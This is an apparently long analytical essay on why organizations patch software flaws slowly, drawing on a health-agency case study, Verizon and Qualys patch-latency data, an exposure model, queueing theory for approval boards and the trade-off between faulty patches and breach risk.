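Dissanayake and colleagues studied the logs that three teams at the Australian health agency kept for their meetings with the contractor. The logs covered October 2016 to May 2021 and listed 268 tasks, 232 of them closed. Of the closed tasks, 132 missed the agency's time limits and 57 met them. The researchers excluded the rest, mostly because they were duplicates, lacked dates or had nothing to do with patching. They also observed 66 meetings to check their reading of the logs.

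Most late tasks had several causes. The researchers recorded 417 in all, about three per task.

| Cause | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of coordination | 24.9% | A hospital doesn't reply, or somebody misses an email |
| Late inputs from others | 16.8% | A team is waiting for a scan report or server details |
| Complexity of patches | 13.7% | A patch is faulty or conflicts with old software |
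| Need for human expertise | 13.4% | An engineer has to troubleshoot or install by hand |
| Lack of capacity | 9.6% | The one person with the right skills is overloaded |
| Organizational rules and calendars | 7.4% | Management approval, change freezes |
| Limits on downtime | 6.0% | A service can't stop for a restart |
| Limitations of tools | 4.6% | A scanner misses a flaw |
| Poor planning and execution | 3.6% | An installation overruns its window |

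Coordination and late inputs account for 41.7% of the causes of delay, more than four times the share for lack of capacity. Most of these problems arose between the agency's teams and the contractor, rather than with hospitals or software makers. For example, the teams had no shared online record of server details, so they had to wait for colleagues to send the details. Staff sometimes didn't know who was handling a related task. An AI agent could fix much of this without taking over anyone's decisions.

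Other delays protected patients. Even after the ambulance service had approved a patch, staff always phoned before installing it to make sure they wouldn't shut the system down during an operation.

The deployment phase accounted for 54% of the late tasks, and testing and verification accounted for 15% each. A maintenance window usually lasted four hours, which was too short for patches that needed several restarts. By late morning on 31 May 2017, staff had completed only 72.9% of the scheduled installations and had to request two more windows.

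The longest delays were in assessment and in testing, where late tasks overran by an average of 3.6 months. Faster approval of maintenance windows would help with the most common kind of delay but do little for these longer ones.

### What the logs leave out

The researchers counted causes but did not time them. A missed email that cost one day could count as much as a software conflict that cost six months. Three tasks that the paper reproduces from the logs show how different obstacles could each take up most of a year:

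| Task | Time planned | Time taken | Obstacle in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade an outdated browser | 1 week | 11 months | Approval of the contractor's quote |
| Update various products | 1 week | 12 months | Many patches couldn't be installed on the old versions |
| Patch servers at country sites | 2 weeks | 7 months | Installation was too slow for the maintenance window |

An agent that followed up on the approval might have shortened the browser's patch delay by months. The country servers needed a faster way to install patches, and the log includes a proposal to put patching software on the servers themselves.

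The categories also overlap. On 9 August 2019, staff were "Waiting for the customer's confirmation of the new patch window" because a patch needed several restarts. The researchers use this entry to illustrate limits on downtime, but it could equally illustrate coordination. One of their examples of lack of capacity is a server that staff couldn't patch while a backup was running, so one team had to propose a new window to another. Reclassifying such entries would raise coordination's share. But a colleague who takes a month to reply may have too much work, in which case the real cause is lack of capacity.

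The researchers did not count coordination problems in the 57 tasks that finished on time, so it is also unclear how well these problems distinguish late tasks from punctual ones. They left out the 36 tasks still open, which may include some of the worst delays. A log kept for meetings between two organizations also probably contains a higher share of tasks that needed discussion than an average sample of patches would.

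A task can also be late when the server is already patched. In December 2019, staff had a working solution to an installation error but kept the task open until they confirmed it with the January patches.

The study is good evidence that coordination problems are common in a large health system with an outside contractor. It can't show what share of the lost time those problems caused, and the balance of causes may differ elsewhere. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a much older study in which Genuchten examined six projects in one software development department and attributed most delays to lack of capacity.

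### How nine days and 43 days can both be right

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR, 2026) covers incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Its patching figures describe flaws in the KEV catalog. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that the median time to fully fix such a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. The table adds details from *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026), by the security company Zafran, and from CPO Magazine. The 50% figure is the remainder after subtracting the other two figures for that year.

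| KEV flaws in Verizon's data | Previous year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Partly fixed | 50% | 58% |
| Not fixed at all | 12% | 16% |

Qualys supplied Verizon with about a billion records from its customers' systems. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days over the same two years.

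Both medians can be right because they measure different things. Qualys times the fix for each instance, meaning one flaw on one machine. Verizon times the full fix, which appears to mean that an organization has dealt with the flaw on every affected machine. Suppose a hospital finds the same flaw on ten servers and fixes them after 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 9, 14, 21, 30 and 43 days. The median time per server is nine days, but the full fix took 43 days.

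The same distinction helps explain why Qualys' customers closed 91% of instances while organizations fully fixed only 26% of flaws. If a hospital has 14 affected servers and each has an independent 91% chance of being fixed, the hospital has only a 27% chance of fixing all 14.

The nine-day median, and presumably the 43-day one, covers only the patching that organizations finished, so neither describes the typical unpatched machine. Half of Qualys' closed instances are about 46% of all instances, so about 54% were still open nine days after detection.

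The companies in these samples may also patch faster than most, since Qualys' customers pay to have their systems scanned. Bitsight's much broader external scans gave a median patch time of 174 days for flaws in the catalog.

### Four years of survival curves

A survival curve avoids part of this problem because it includes unfixed flaws. Qualys drew one for each of four reporting years, which run from November to October. The first rows of the table give the share of instances still open after CISA added the flaw to its catalog.

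| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open after 7 days | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Open after 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Open after 91 days | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| Open after 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Total instances | 68.7 million | 120.8 million | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Median days from detection to closure | 11 | 12 | 9 | 9 |

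The area under a survival curve measures total exposure. Qualys illustrates this with Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool that affected about 400 machines at an average organization. One machine left vulnerable for one day counts as one exposure-day. The organization accumulated about 6,200 exposure-days in the first 23 days after disclosure, and by then it had fixed more than half of the machines. It accumulated another 14,600 afterwards, or 70% of the total since disclosure. Most of the exposure therefore came from the machines that took longest to patch, which have little effect on the median patching time.

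The catalog-based curve can also get worse without any change in how defenders work. If attackers start using flaws sooner, CISA will list them sooner, and organizations will have had less time to patch before the listing. Qualys' customers had fixed 16.6% of instances before the listing in 2023–24 and 12.1% in 2024–25. From Qualys' counts, about 80% of instances were still open on the day of listing in 2023–24 and 86% in 2024–25. That difference of more than five points accounts for most of the eight-point gap a week after listing.

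### The evidence for a capacity limit

Qualys argues that its customers worked as fast as before but had too much to do. Between 2023–24 and 2024–25, the number of instances grew by 78%, while the number closed grew by 68%.

A lack of capacity could produce this pattern. In a hypothetical clinic, staff can fix 12 flaws a year, and each fix takes nine days from detection. They fix every flaw in a year with 11, but only 12 in a year with 16. The median time for completed fixes stays at nine days, while the share of flaws fixed falls from 100% to 75%. The flaw counts are from Zafran, which reports that the median organization faced 11 KEV flaws in the first year and 16 in the second.

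The clinic can keep the median the same only by starting some fixes promptly and putting others aside. If it handled every flaw in order of arrival, a backlog would delay them all. Dataminr's *What the 2026 Verizon DBIR Is Really Telling CISOs* (2026), also from a security vendor, attributes the worse results to "prioritization, not capacity". The two explanations are compatible, since the order of work matters most when there isn't time to do everything.

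However, several of Qualys' figures are evidence against a fixed limit on capacity. From 2022–23 to 2023–24, the number of instances more than doubled, yet customers left a smaller share open at every point on the curve. If there was a limit, they hadn't reached it by then, and only one year of worse results supports the claim that they have reached it now.

In the first week after a vulnerability was listed, Qualys customers closed about 60 million instances in 2023–24 and 93 million in 2024–25. Atkinson, of the Center for Internet Security, describes patching productivity as stagnant, citing Verizon data showing that full fixes took longer. Qualys' counts suggest that output grew, but more slowly than the workload.

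The workload probably grew less than the number of instances. The main part of Qualys' report attributes some of the growth to covering more organizations, though an appendix calls the increase in organizations modest. Software can also install one update on a thousand laptops with little more human effort than on a hundred. The median organization's increase from 11 flaws to 16 may be a better guide to how many decisions its staff faced.

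Late patching was common long before this increase, so the extra work in 2025 may explain why patching got worse but not why it was already slow. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2007 survey in which 70% of 50 system administrators avoided installing patches because testing, installation and the reporting of problems were poorly connected. They also cite a 2015 study by Nappa and colleagues, who found that organizations and users installed only 14% of patches on time and that the pace depended on whether installation was automatic or manual.

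### What Verizon meant by the "speed of light"

The best-known argument for a limit is Verizon's comment on these data, quoted in runZero's *Beyond bugs* (2026). Verizon noted that organizations at their best fix only 30–40% of KEV instances in the first week after detection. It wrote that this "might be an initial measurement of the 'speed of light'" for fixing flaws, meaning a theoretical limit, and concluded that the key strategy is to choose the right instances to fix.

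Saeed Abbasi, who runs threat research at Qualys, gives the remark a different emphasis in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Abbasi describes a limit on any process bound by "human triage, change-windows, and approval gates", none of which appear in the sentence that runZero quotes. Qualys sells automatic patching, and Abbasi's version supports the case for it.

Alex Pinto, the DBIR's lead author at Verizon, was less cautious at a presentation in May than in print. He said "We have reached the speed of light", according to IT Brew. Pinto blamed the volume of patches rather than lazy staff, and advised organizations to expose fewer systems to attackers. Tod Beardsley, a former CISA official, also thinks security teams reached their maximum capacity in 2024. He recommends a better inventory of systems, which his current employer, runZero, sells.

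The comparison with the speed of light is misleading, because the figure is an average over thousands of organizations and some patch much faster. In 2024–25, Qualys' customers fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA listed them.

The share of instances that customers closed within a week of detection has changed little. It was 38% in 2021–22, 37% the next year, and then 42% and 40%, while the number of instances grew almost eightfold. If a shortage of staff were the main obstacle in the first week, this share should have fallen sharply as the work grew, unless capacity grew at the same rate.

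A fixed patching schedule would explain the steady share more simply. If an organization patches all its machines on the same day each month and new flaws appear on random days, it will fix about 23% of the flaws within a week of their appearance, because a week is about 23% of a month. That share will be the same whether there are ten flaws or a hundred. Adding some machines that update automatically would raise it towards the observed 40%. Qualys attributes the steady share partly to change-control windows and testing requirements, which depend on scheduling and approval as much as on staff numbers.

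### Machines that stay unpatched

The differences between types of system also suggest that volume isn't the main obstacle. Qualys looked closely at 52 prominent flaws. For those on laptops and other endpoints, the median time to closure was generally under 14 days, even when a single flaw produced more than 12 million records. Servers and network equipment took far longer:

| Product with the flaw | Median days to closure |
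|---|---|
| Endpoints and desktop software, generally | Under 14 |
| Veeam backup software | 116 |
| Oracle WebLogic application server | 125 |
| F5 network equipment | 231 |
| Cisco IOS XE network equipment | 232 |

Organizations already have software that patches endpoints automatically. Qualys attributes the delays on servers and network equipment to change windows, limits on downtime and manual updates, which fits the health agency's experience. Qualys chose the 52 flaws because it had complete records of when attackers first used them, so the sample isn't random and probably favors well-known flaws.

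WinRAR, a file-compression program, is an exception to the pattern. Organizations took an average of 137 days to fix a serious flaw in it, and about 15% of vulnerable systems were still unpatched a year after disclosure, although updating a program like this doesn't require a hospital to close its laboratory. Qualys attributes slow patching in general partly to forgotten servers, remote laptops and equipment unknown to the IT department. An inventory would help with these problems more than faster approval of patches.

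Other machines are known about and still don't get patched. In 2024–25, the share of instances still open fell only from 9.7% to 9.0% between day 280 and day 364. Qualys estimates that about 47 million instances are stuck. Its suggested reasons include old technology, critical systems that can't be stopped, and uncertainty about who owns a machine. Only some of these machines are impossible to patch, since a server without an owner may only need someone to take responsibility for it.

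The figure of 47 million also needs some caution, because some of the instances that look permanent may close later. Qualys warns that it had less time to observe flaws listed late in the year, and that day 364 does not represent a full year of observation for all of them. Earlier groups have had longer to shrink. Customers' open instances from 2023–24 fell from 15.1 million at day 364 to 10.7 million when Qualys stopped counting. For 2024–25 the two figures are almost equal, at 47.3 million and 47.1 million, probably because hardly any extra time had passed.

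Machines that can't take a patch help explain why so many flaws remain partly fixed. CPO Magazine suggests conflicts with old systems as one reason for the 58% figure. Such machines are a weaker explanation for the drop in full fixes from 38% to 26% in a single year, since the number of old systems doesn't grow that quickly. CISA may have listed more flaws in hard-to-patch products that year, but the published totals can't distinguish that effect from a staff shortage.

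### Measurements that would separate the causes

Coordination slows patching partly by using up engineers' time. Suppose a hospital's engineers have 120 hours a month for patching, and each patch takes two hours of technical work and four hours of emails, meetings and rescheduling. They can install 20 patches a month. If an AI agent halved the coordination time, they could install 30, while halving the technical work would allow only 24. To an outsider, the hospital would seem short of engineers, though its engineers spend most of their patching hours on coordination.

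The health agency's teams installed an emergency patch within 48 hours, which showed that the technical work could be quick. But engineers drop other jobs in an emergency and managers respond faster, so both capacity and coordination improve. The case therefore can't show how much of the usual delay comes from each.

More recent data could help show whether capacity or timetables slow patching more. Verizon's and Qualys' figures all stop in 2025, and Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon gathered its data before Anthropic released Claude Mythos. If Verizon keeps its usual calendar, the next DBIR will cover November 2025 to October 2026, when AI-assisted discovery led to many more fixes. The share of flaws fixed within a week of detection should fall as the load rises if capacity is the main limit, but stay near 40% if timetables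 matter more.

Even that test would show only which explanation fits better on average. To see where the time went on a particular patch, an organization needs time stamps for the work, waiting and approval on that patch. In the invented examples below, three hospitals each take 43 days to install a patch.

| Days spent | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a free engineer | 31 | 2 | 2 |
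| Technical work | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting for approval | 3 | 32 | 3 |
| Waiting for the maintenance window | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Waiting for the supplier to correct the patch | 0 | 0 | 29 |

Hospital A needs more engineers or tools that save them work. Hospital B would gain most from quicker approval, and Hospital C depends on its supplier. All three would look the same in a log with only start and end dates.

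Patch records should also show when the approver opened each request and when they answered it. A manager who opens a request after 30 days and answers within an hour may be overloaded, while one who opens it on day 1 and answers on day 32 may be reluctant or waiting for information from someone else.

Collecting these records need not take much extra work. The health agency's staff already marked each task as new, in progress, on hold, being monitored or closed. If the log had saved the date of each status change and the reason for each hold, the researchers could have measured how long each cause of delay lasted.

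## What each faster step is worth

Speeding up a step can't save more time than the step takes. If a step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the total falls by a fraction *p* × (1 − 1/*s*), a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Making a step ten times faster saves 4.5% of the total if the step took 5% of it, while doubling the speed of a step that took 90% saves 45%.

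An unpatched system is in danger only once attackers have a working exploit, so the safety gained from faster patching depends on when attackers get one as well as on how much time is saved. Estimating that gain requires a model of both attackers and defenders.

### A model of the race

Lohn and Jackson (2022) built such a model at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, using data from studies published between 2015 and 2018. The model follows a flaw from the day it is publicly disclosed, when about 78% of flaws already have a patch. For the other 22%, it uses three formulas, in which *t* is a number of days and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*.

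| Share | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Patches written *t* days after disclosure | 1 − exp(−(*t*/18.2)^0.57) | Half within 10 days, average 29 days |
| Systems patched *t* days after the patch's release | 1 − exp(−*t*/144) | Half within 100 days, average 144 days |
| Flaws with an exploit *t* days after disclosure | 0.135 × *t*^0.349 × exp(−0.00079*t*) | Half within about seven weeks |

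The formula for the time it takes to write a patch is a Weibull distribution with an exponent of 0.57. Because the exponent is below one, a patch becomes less likely to appear on any given day the longer it has been missing, and a few very late patches pull the average far above the median. Deployment, the time from a patch's release to its installation, follows an exponential distribution, so each unpatched system has about a 0.7% chance of being patched each day, however long it has waited.

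In the model, exposure is the share of systems still unpatched multiplied by the share of flaws that have an exploit. On day 55, the writing and deployment delays together leave 78% of systems unpatched, and 52% of flaws have an exploit. Exposure peaks that day at 41%, and after a year it is still 8.5%.

### Faster writing or faster deployment

The next table gives exposure for the same 22% of flaws when one or two steps speed up. The figures come from recalculating the model with its published formulas.

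| What speeds up | Peak | Day 100 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% (day 55) | 37% | 8.5% |
| Patches written instantly | 36% (day 45) | 31% | 6% |
| Deployment five times faster | 28% (day 18) | 10% | Under 1% |
| Exploits written instantly | 100% (day 0) | 60% | 11% |
| Exploits and patches both written instantly | 100% (day 0) | 50% | 8% |
| Exploits written instantly, deployment five times faster | 100% (day 0) | 15% | Under 1% |

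Even a perfect patch-writing machine would reduce exposure less than a partial improvement in deployment would. It also wouldn't fully offset a perfect exploit-writing machine. With both machines, half of all systems would be exposed on day 100, compared with 37% with neither.

Lohn and Jackson's policy brief *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022) reaches the same conclusion but overstates the contrast. It says faster deployment lowers exposure on day 100 by "400 percent", but exposure can't fall by more than 100%. The recalculated fall is 74%, or about fourfold. The brief describes the effect of instant patch writing as twenty times smaller, but that fall is 17%, so the effect is only a little over four times smaller. The brief also understates how much faster deployment lowers peak exposure, putting the drop at about 25% when it is closer to a third.

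Faster deployment helps more than faster patch writing, and the difference is larger across all flaws than in the table. Four in five flaws already have a patch on the day of disclosure, so writing patches faster would not help with those. Overall exposure on day 100 is 32%. Writing patches instantly would lower it to 31%, and deploying them five times faster would lower it to 4%.

The average delays give a similar result. Writing a patch takes 29 days after disclosure for 22% of flaws, and the rest already have a patch at disclosure, so the average is 6.5 days. Deployment takes 144 days. Writing patches instantly would therefore save 6.5 days out of about 150, while deploying them five times faster would save 115. An organization that installed its patches a week sooner would gain as much as it would from fully automating patch writing.

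Deployment speed matters even more when attackers develop exploits quickly. If they have an exploit on the day a patch comes out, 81% of systems in the original model are still open to attack thirty days later. Deploying patches five times faster reduces that to 35%.

### The same sums with newer figures

The assumption that exploits appear instantly is now close to reality for many flaws, since the average first attack comes before the patch. Verizon's median of 43 days to fully fix a known exploited flaw implies an average of 62 days if the delays are exponentially distributed. With that average, making deployment five times faster would save about 50 days, instead of the 115 days calculated from older inputs, and would cut the share of systems unpatched after 30 days from 62% to 9%.

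Patch writing may have become a larger part of the total. In Anthropic's May figures, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and the true average is probably longer because most were still unpatched. If every flaw waited two weeks for a patch, writing patches instantly would save 14 days per flaw, or more than a quarter of the saving from faster deployment. But most of that wait comes before the public learns of the flaw, and that part endangers users only if an attacker has found the flaw independently.

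Newer data also cast doubt on the shape of the deployment curve. Lohn and Jackson's scenario of fivefold faster deployment leaves 38% of systems unpatched after 28 days, close to the 35% that Abbasi reports for Qualys' customers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Qualys starts counting when CISA lists a flaw, but patching of urgent flaws in the first month may already be about as fast as in the scenario.

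The curves then separate, with practically nothing unpatched after a year in the scenario but 9% of instances still open in the Qualys data. Averaged over all instances, that 9% adds 33 days of exposure, more than the entire 29-day average in the fast scenario. Speeding up the usual process does little for those instances if it never reaches them.

### What the model leaves out

The model starts at disclosure, so it excludes earlier zero-day attacks. It also omits the strongest argument for faster technical work, which is that AI can remove flaws before a product ships. A flaw that never ships saves users the full 150 days, so software makers would have to catch about 77% of flaws before release to match the benefit of deploying patches five times faster.

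The model also weights every system equally, but attackers prefer some targets to others. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 machines and outsiders can reach 20 of them over the internet. If it patches the other 980 first, its unpatched share falls to 2%, but outsiders can still attack all 20 machines they could reach before. Patching those 20 first would leave 98% unpatched but probably do more good.

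Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that they treat the stages as independent, although flaws that are quick to exploit may also be quick to patch. Their exploit formula is unrealistic over long periods because it peaks at 80% after about 442 days and then declines, which would require attackers to lose exploits they had already written.

The model doesn't divide deployment into work and waiting, which is its most important omission for the dispute over AI. Suppose technical tasks take five of the 144 days and the other 139 are spent waiting for approvals, free staff and maintenance windows. An AI tool that did all the technical tasks instantly would save five days, which is less than the 6.5 saved by writing the patch instantly. To make deployment five times faster, it would also have to remove most of the waiting. The policy brief suggests that better testing could make administrators confident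 enough to update sooner, which would shorten the wait, but the model can't show by how much.

There is little data to settle how much each faster step is worth. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper about releasing AI models for anyone to download, lists the time from getting access to a model to installing tested protection among the quantities nobody has measured.

### How more patches can slow every patch

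Lohn and Jackson's model also treats each flaw separately, so a surge in new patches doesn't change how long each one takes to install. In a real organization, patches wait for the same engineers and approval board, and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes the resulting delays.

In the simplest kind of queue, the average time from joining the line to being finished is

*W* = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

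where both rates are per week and *W* is in weeks. The delay depends on spare capacity, which shrinks much faster than the load grows. Suppose a hospital's change advisory board can review 20 changes a week. If 12 arrive, each takes 1/8 of a week on average, or 21 hours. If AI helps software makers find more flaws and the number of changes rises by half, to 18, each takes half a week.

| Changes arriving per week | Spare capacity | Average delay |
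|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 21 hours |
| 15 | 5 | 34 hours |
| 18 | 2 | 3.5 days |
| 19 | 1 | 7 days |
| 20 or more | None | Keeps growing |

A 50% rise in load has made the delay four times as long for every change, including urgent patches that would have arrived anyway. Finding flaws faster can therefore slow patching if nothing else changes.

*Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a logistics company's security tickets from 2019 onwards. The number of open tickets stayed around 100 for several years, then rose towards 500 in 2025. The researchers attribute the rise to new, highly sensitive detection software that raised more alerts. Many of those tickets were alerts rather than patches, but the company's staff still had to deal with them.

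#### When the formula holds

The formula assumes that changes arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution, and that the board reviews changes one at a time in order of arrival. It gives the long-run average, and only if changes arrive more slowly than the board can review them.

Batched arrivals affect the delay far more than variation in review times does. If every review took exactly the same time, the rise from 12 changes a week to 18 would triple the delay instead of quadrupling it. But many suppliers release patches once a month. If the hospital's 12 changes a week arrived as 52 on a single day each month, each would take 1.3 weeks on average, ten times as long as the formula gives for the same load. A board that meets every two weeks adds another week on average, even when it has almost nothing to review.

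Very long repair delays are also more common than an exponential distribution predicts. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) saw this pattern in over 4,000 flaws that Google's automated testing service found in open-source projects. At the logistics company, resolution times clustered around seven days, which Yun and colleagues link to the company's service targets. This suggests that staff were partly working to a deadline rather than finishing each ticket as soon as they could.

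Verizon's figures, which cover more than 13,000 organizations according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, offer a rough check on how much patch latency comes from queues. Fixes slowed from 32 days to 43 as the number of flaws rose from 11 to 16. If the queueing formula alone explained that slowdown, organizations would have been using 36% of their capacity in the first year and 52% in the second, so they wouldn't have been overloaded in either year.

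More likely, the formula covers only part of the delay. Known exploited flaws are a small part of all patching work, so an organization's total load may have grown by much less than 45%. Much of the 43 days may also be time that doesn't depend on load, such as the wait for a monthly patch day. The board in the example would have to receive 19.8 changes a week, 99% of its capacity, before the queue alone caused a five-week delay.

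### How long the extra load might last

Staff could eventually clear the backlog from a temporary rise in patches, but a permanent rise would need permanent changes. Lohn and Jackson model the rate at which a tester finds new flaws as proportional to *t*^(−α), where *t* is the time spent searching and α measures how quickly the rate falls. The tester eventually runs out of flaws to find if α is above one, but keeps finding them if α is below one, at least until the software has none left.

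The brief takes α to be about three for basic fuzzing and 0.4 for bug bounty hunters. With these settings, a fuzzer would find about 43 flaws in a program, nearly all within ten weeks. Bounty hunters would find about 97 in the first year and 416 over ten years. The brief therefore favors tools that search faster over tools that search more creatively, because a fast search could finish before the software goes on sale.

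AI models that read code are more like the bug hunters than the fuzzer, which suggests that patches will keep coming for a long time. But Chauvin estimates that one model found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed, which would leave few for later searches to find. Both could be true of different software.

Even a complete search for flaws wouldn't stop new ones from appearing, because developers keep writing new code. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models hidden flaws as a pool that refills. Faster discovery drains the pool and causes a surge of patches. After the surge, the patching load depends on how quickly new flaws get into the software and how many its makers remove before anyone has to patch them. A hospital might need extra reviewers during the surge, but its long-term load depends on its software suppliers.

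### More capacity or fewer reviews

An overloaded board can review changes faster or review fewer of them. The table compares several ways to relieve the hospital's board once it receives 18 changes a week.

| Response | Changes reviewed per week | Capacity per week | Average delay over all 18 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 20 | 84 hours |
| Add 10% to capacity | 18 | 22 | 42 hours |
| Add 50% to capacity | 18 | 30 | 14 hours |
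| Exempt a third of changes | 12 | 20 | 14 hours |
| Double capacity | 18 | 40 | 8 hours |

When the board is working close to capacity, small improvements have large effects. Reviewing two more changes a week would halve the delay, and clearer requests drafted by an AI agent might make that possible. Exempting six safe changes a week from review would cut the average delay as much as increasing the board's capacity by half. The exempt changes would go through at once, and the remaining 12 would take 21 hours each.

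The two approaches differ as the load grows. Suppose it doubles again, to 36 changes a week. A board with a capacity of 30 would fall six changes further behind every week. A board with a capacity of 20 that exempted half of all changes would review 18 and keep up, though each would take 3.5 days. Exempting a share of changes removes more reviews as the load grows, without the hospital having to hire more staff each time. The example assumes that exempt changes need no review and cause no extra work later. An exempt patch that broke the pathology server could lose the hospital more time than the exemption had saved.

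Faghani compared extra capacity with containment in a simulated network of 260 systems, a few of which were hubs connected to many others. In the simulation, AI found flaws eight times as fast as before. The risk score weighted each compromised system by its importance.

| Defense | Backlog per system | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Double the capacity to fix flaws | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Segmentation that cuts spread between systems by 60% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
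| Both | 0.34 | 0.62 |

In these results, doubling capacity worked better than segmentation, and adding segmentation to doubled capacity helped only slightly. According to the paper's abstract, however, segmentation can work better than faster fixing in networks with hubs. The settings are assumptions rather than measurements from a real network, so the ranking could change with stronger segmentation or a smaller increase in capacity.

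### When both sides get faster

Even if AI speeds up attackers and defenders by the same factor, successful attacks can become more frequent. When Yun and colleagues made the discovery of flaws, attacks and patching all four times as fast, the backlog of unpatched flaws stayed the same size, but successful attacks rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. Each flaw was as likely as before to end in a successful attack, but four times as many flaws were discovered in the same amount of time. If faster discovery is only using up a limited stock of old flaws, the extra attacks will stop when the stock runs out.

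Equal improvements can also leave defenders worse off on every flaw. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models defenders who must discover a flaw before they can patch it, while attackers who know about it attract others. Before AI, defenders can patch one flaw per unit of time and 0.8 flaws arrive, which leaves spare capacity of 0.2. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25, and the group of attackers on each flaw grows at a rate of 0.15. Each flaw leads to 34 successful attacks on average.

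| Rate | Before AI | AI doubles both sides' abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' discovery of flaws | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Growth in attackers per flaw | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Doubling patching capacity makes spare capacity six times as large, from 0.2 to 1.2, because the number of new flaws stays at 0.8. If that number doubled too, spare capacity would only double. After patching capacity doubles, discovery is the slower of the defenders' two steps. Attacker numbers grow faster than defenders can find the flaws, so the average number of attacks per flaw is infinite. This happens because the model lets attacker numbers grow exponentially forever. In the paper's other version, attackers lose interest over time, so their numbers stop growing and the average stays finite.

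The example still shows that changing one step alters the value of improving another. Cosandal and colleagues prove that a defender with a fixed total to divide between the discovery rate and patching capacity does best when the discovery rate equals spare patching capacity. Lohn and Jackson's figures reach a similar balance once deployment is five times faster. A flaw that has no patch at disclosure then waits an average of 29 days for somebody to write one and another 29 for an organization to install it, so for those flaws, halving the writing time would save as many days as halving the deployment time.

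## When testing and approval are worth the wait

The calculations so far count every day of delay as a loss. But a patch can break the system it should protect, and organizations test and approve patches partly to prevent that. The delay makes sense if testing and approval prevent more harm from faulty patches than attackers cause in the extra time.

### The best day to patch

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, treated patching as a balance between two risks. The risk from a faulty patch falls over time, because other people install it first and report problems. The risk of a break-in rises as more attackers learn about the flaw. They advise patching at the earliest time *t* when

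*F*(*t*) × cost of an outage + cost of installing ≤ *B*(*t*) × cost of a breach

where *F*(*t*) is the chance that the patch has a fault nobody has reported yet, and *B*(*t*) is the chance of a break-in if the system stays unpatched.

The researchers estimated *F*(*t*) from the security notices for 136 flaws from 1999 to 2001. Software makers never patched 24 of them. They patched the other 112, but later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. The median time until the maker announced the problem was 17.5 days, and the longest was 500. A graph of resolved problems bent at about 10 days and again at about 30, so the researchers recommended patching on one of those days. Adam Shostack, a co-author, later wrote on the Bugtraq mailing list that most replacements came within about 30 days.

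These dates rest on only 20 faulty patches, and the researchers acknowledged that more data would make them more confident the bends were real. They also couldn't measure *B*(*t*), so the 10 and 30 days reflect only the risk of a bad patch. They cite an experiment in which computers with old, unpatched flaws survived on the internet for only days, so even in 2002 a ten-day wait may have been too long for an exposed machine.

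Waiting to install a patch also works only if others install it sooner and find its faults. The researchers joked in a footnote that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it. A staged rollout avoids this problem because the organization finds the faults on its own first few machines.

### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outage costs a hospital $100,000 and a breach costs $2 million. A new patch has a 4% chance of causing an outage, and this chance decays as e^(−*t*/7), where *t* is the number of days since release. If attackers have a chance *r* of breaking in on each day the hospital waits, its expected loss is roughly

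$100,000 × 0.04 × e^(−*t*/7) + $2,000,000 × *r* × *t*

| Days waited | Attack risk 0.01% a day | Attack risk 0.1% a day | Attack risk 0.01% a day, fault risk starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 7 | $2,870 | $15,470 | $1,770 |
| 14 | $3,340 | $28,540 | $2,940 |
| 30 | $6,060 | $60,060 | $6,010 |

At the lower attack risk, the best wait is about seven days. At first, waiting reduces the expected outage loss by $571 a day ($4,000 divided by 7) and adds only $200 a day in expected breach loss. The daily reduction in outage loss shrinks as the patch ages, and it falls to $200 after a little over seven days.

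At the higher attack risk, each day of waiting adds $2,000, so the hospital should patch at once. It should also patch at once at the lower attack risk if better testing by the software maker before release cuts the initial fault risk to 1%, because waiting then saves at most $143 a day.

Two servers in the same hospital could face these two attack risks. A server that outsiders can reach over the internet may belong in the second column, while one deep inside the network belongs in the first. With these costs, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the attack risk exceeds about 0.03% a day, or 10% a year.

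The example picks the patching time with the lowest total loss. This differs slightly from the rule in the 2002 paper by Beattie and colleagues, which is to patch when the two expected losses are equal. That rule often doesn't minimize the total, although they say it does. At the higher attack risk, the losses become equal after 1.6 days, when the total is about $6,400, while patching on the day of release costs $4,000.

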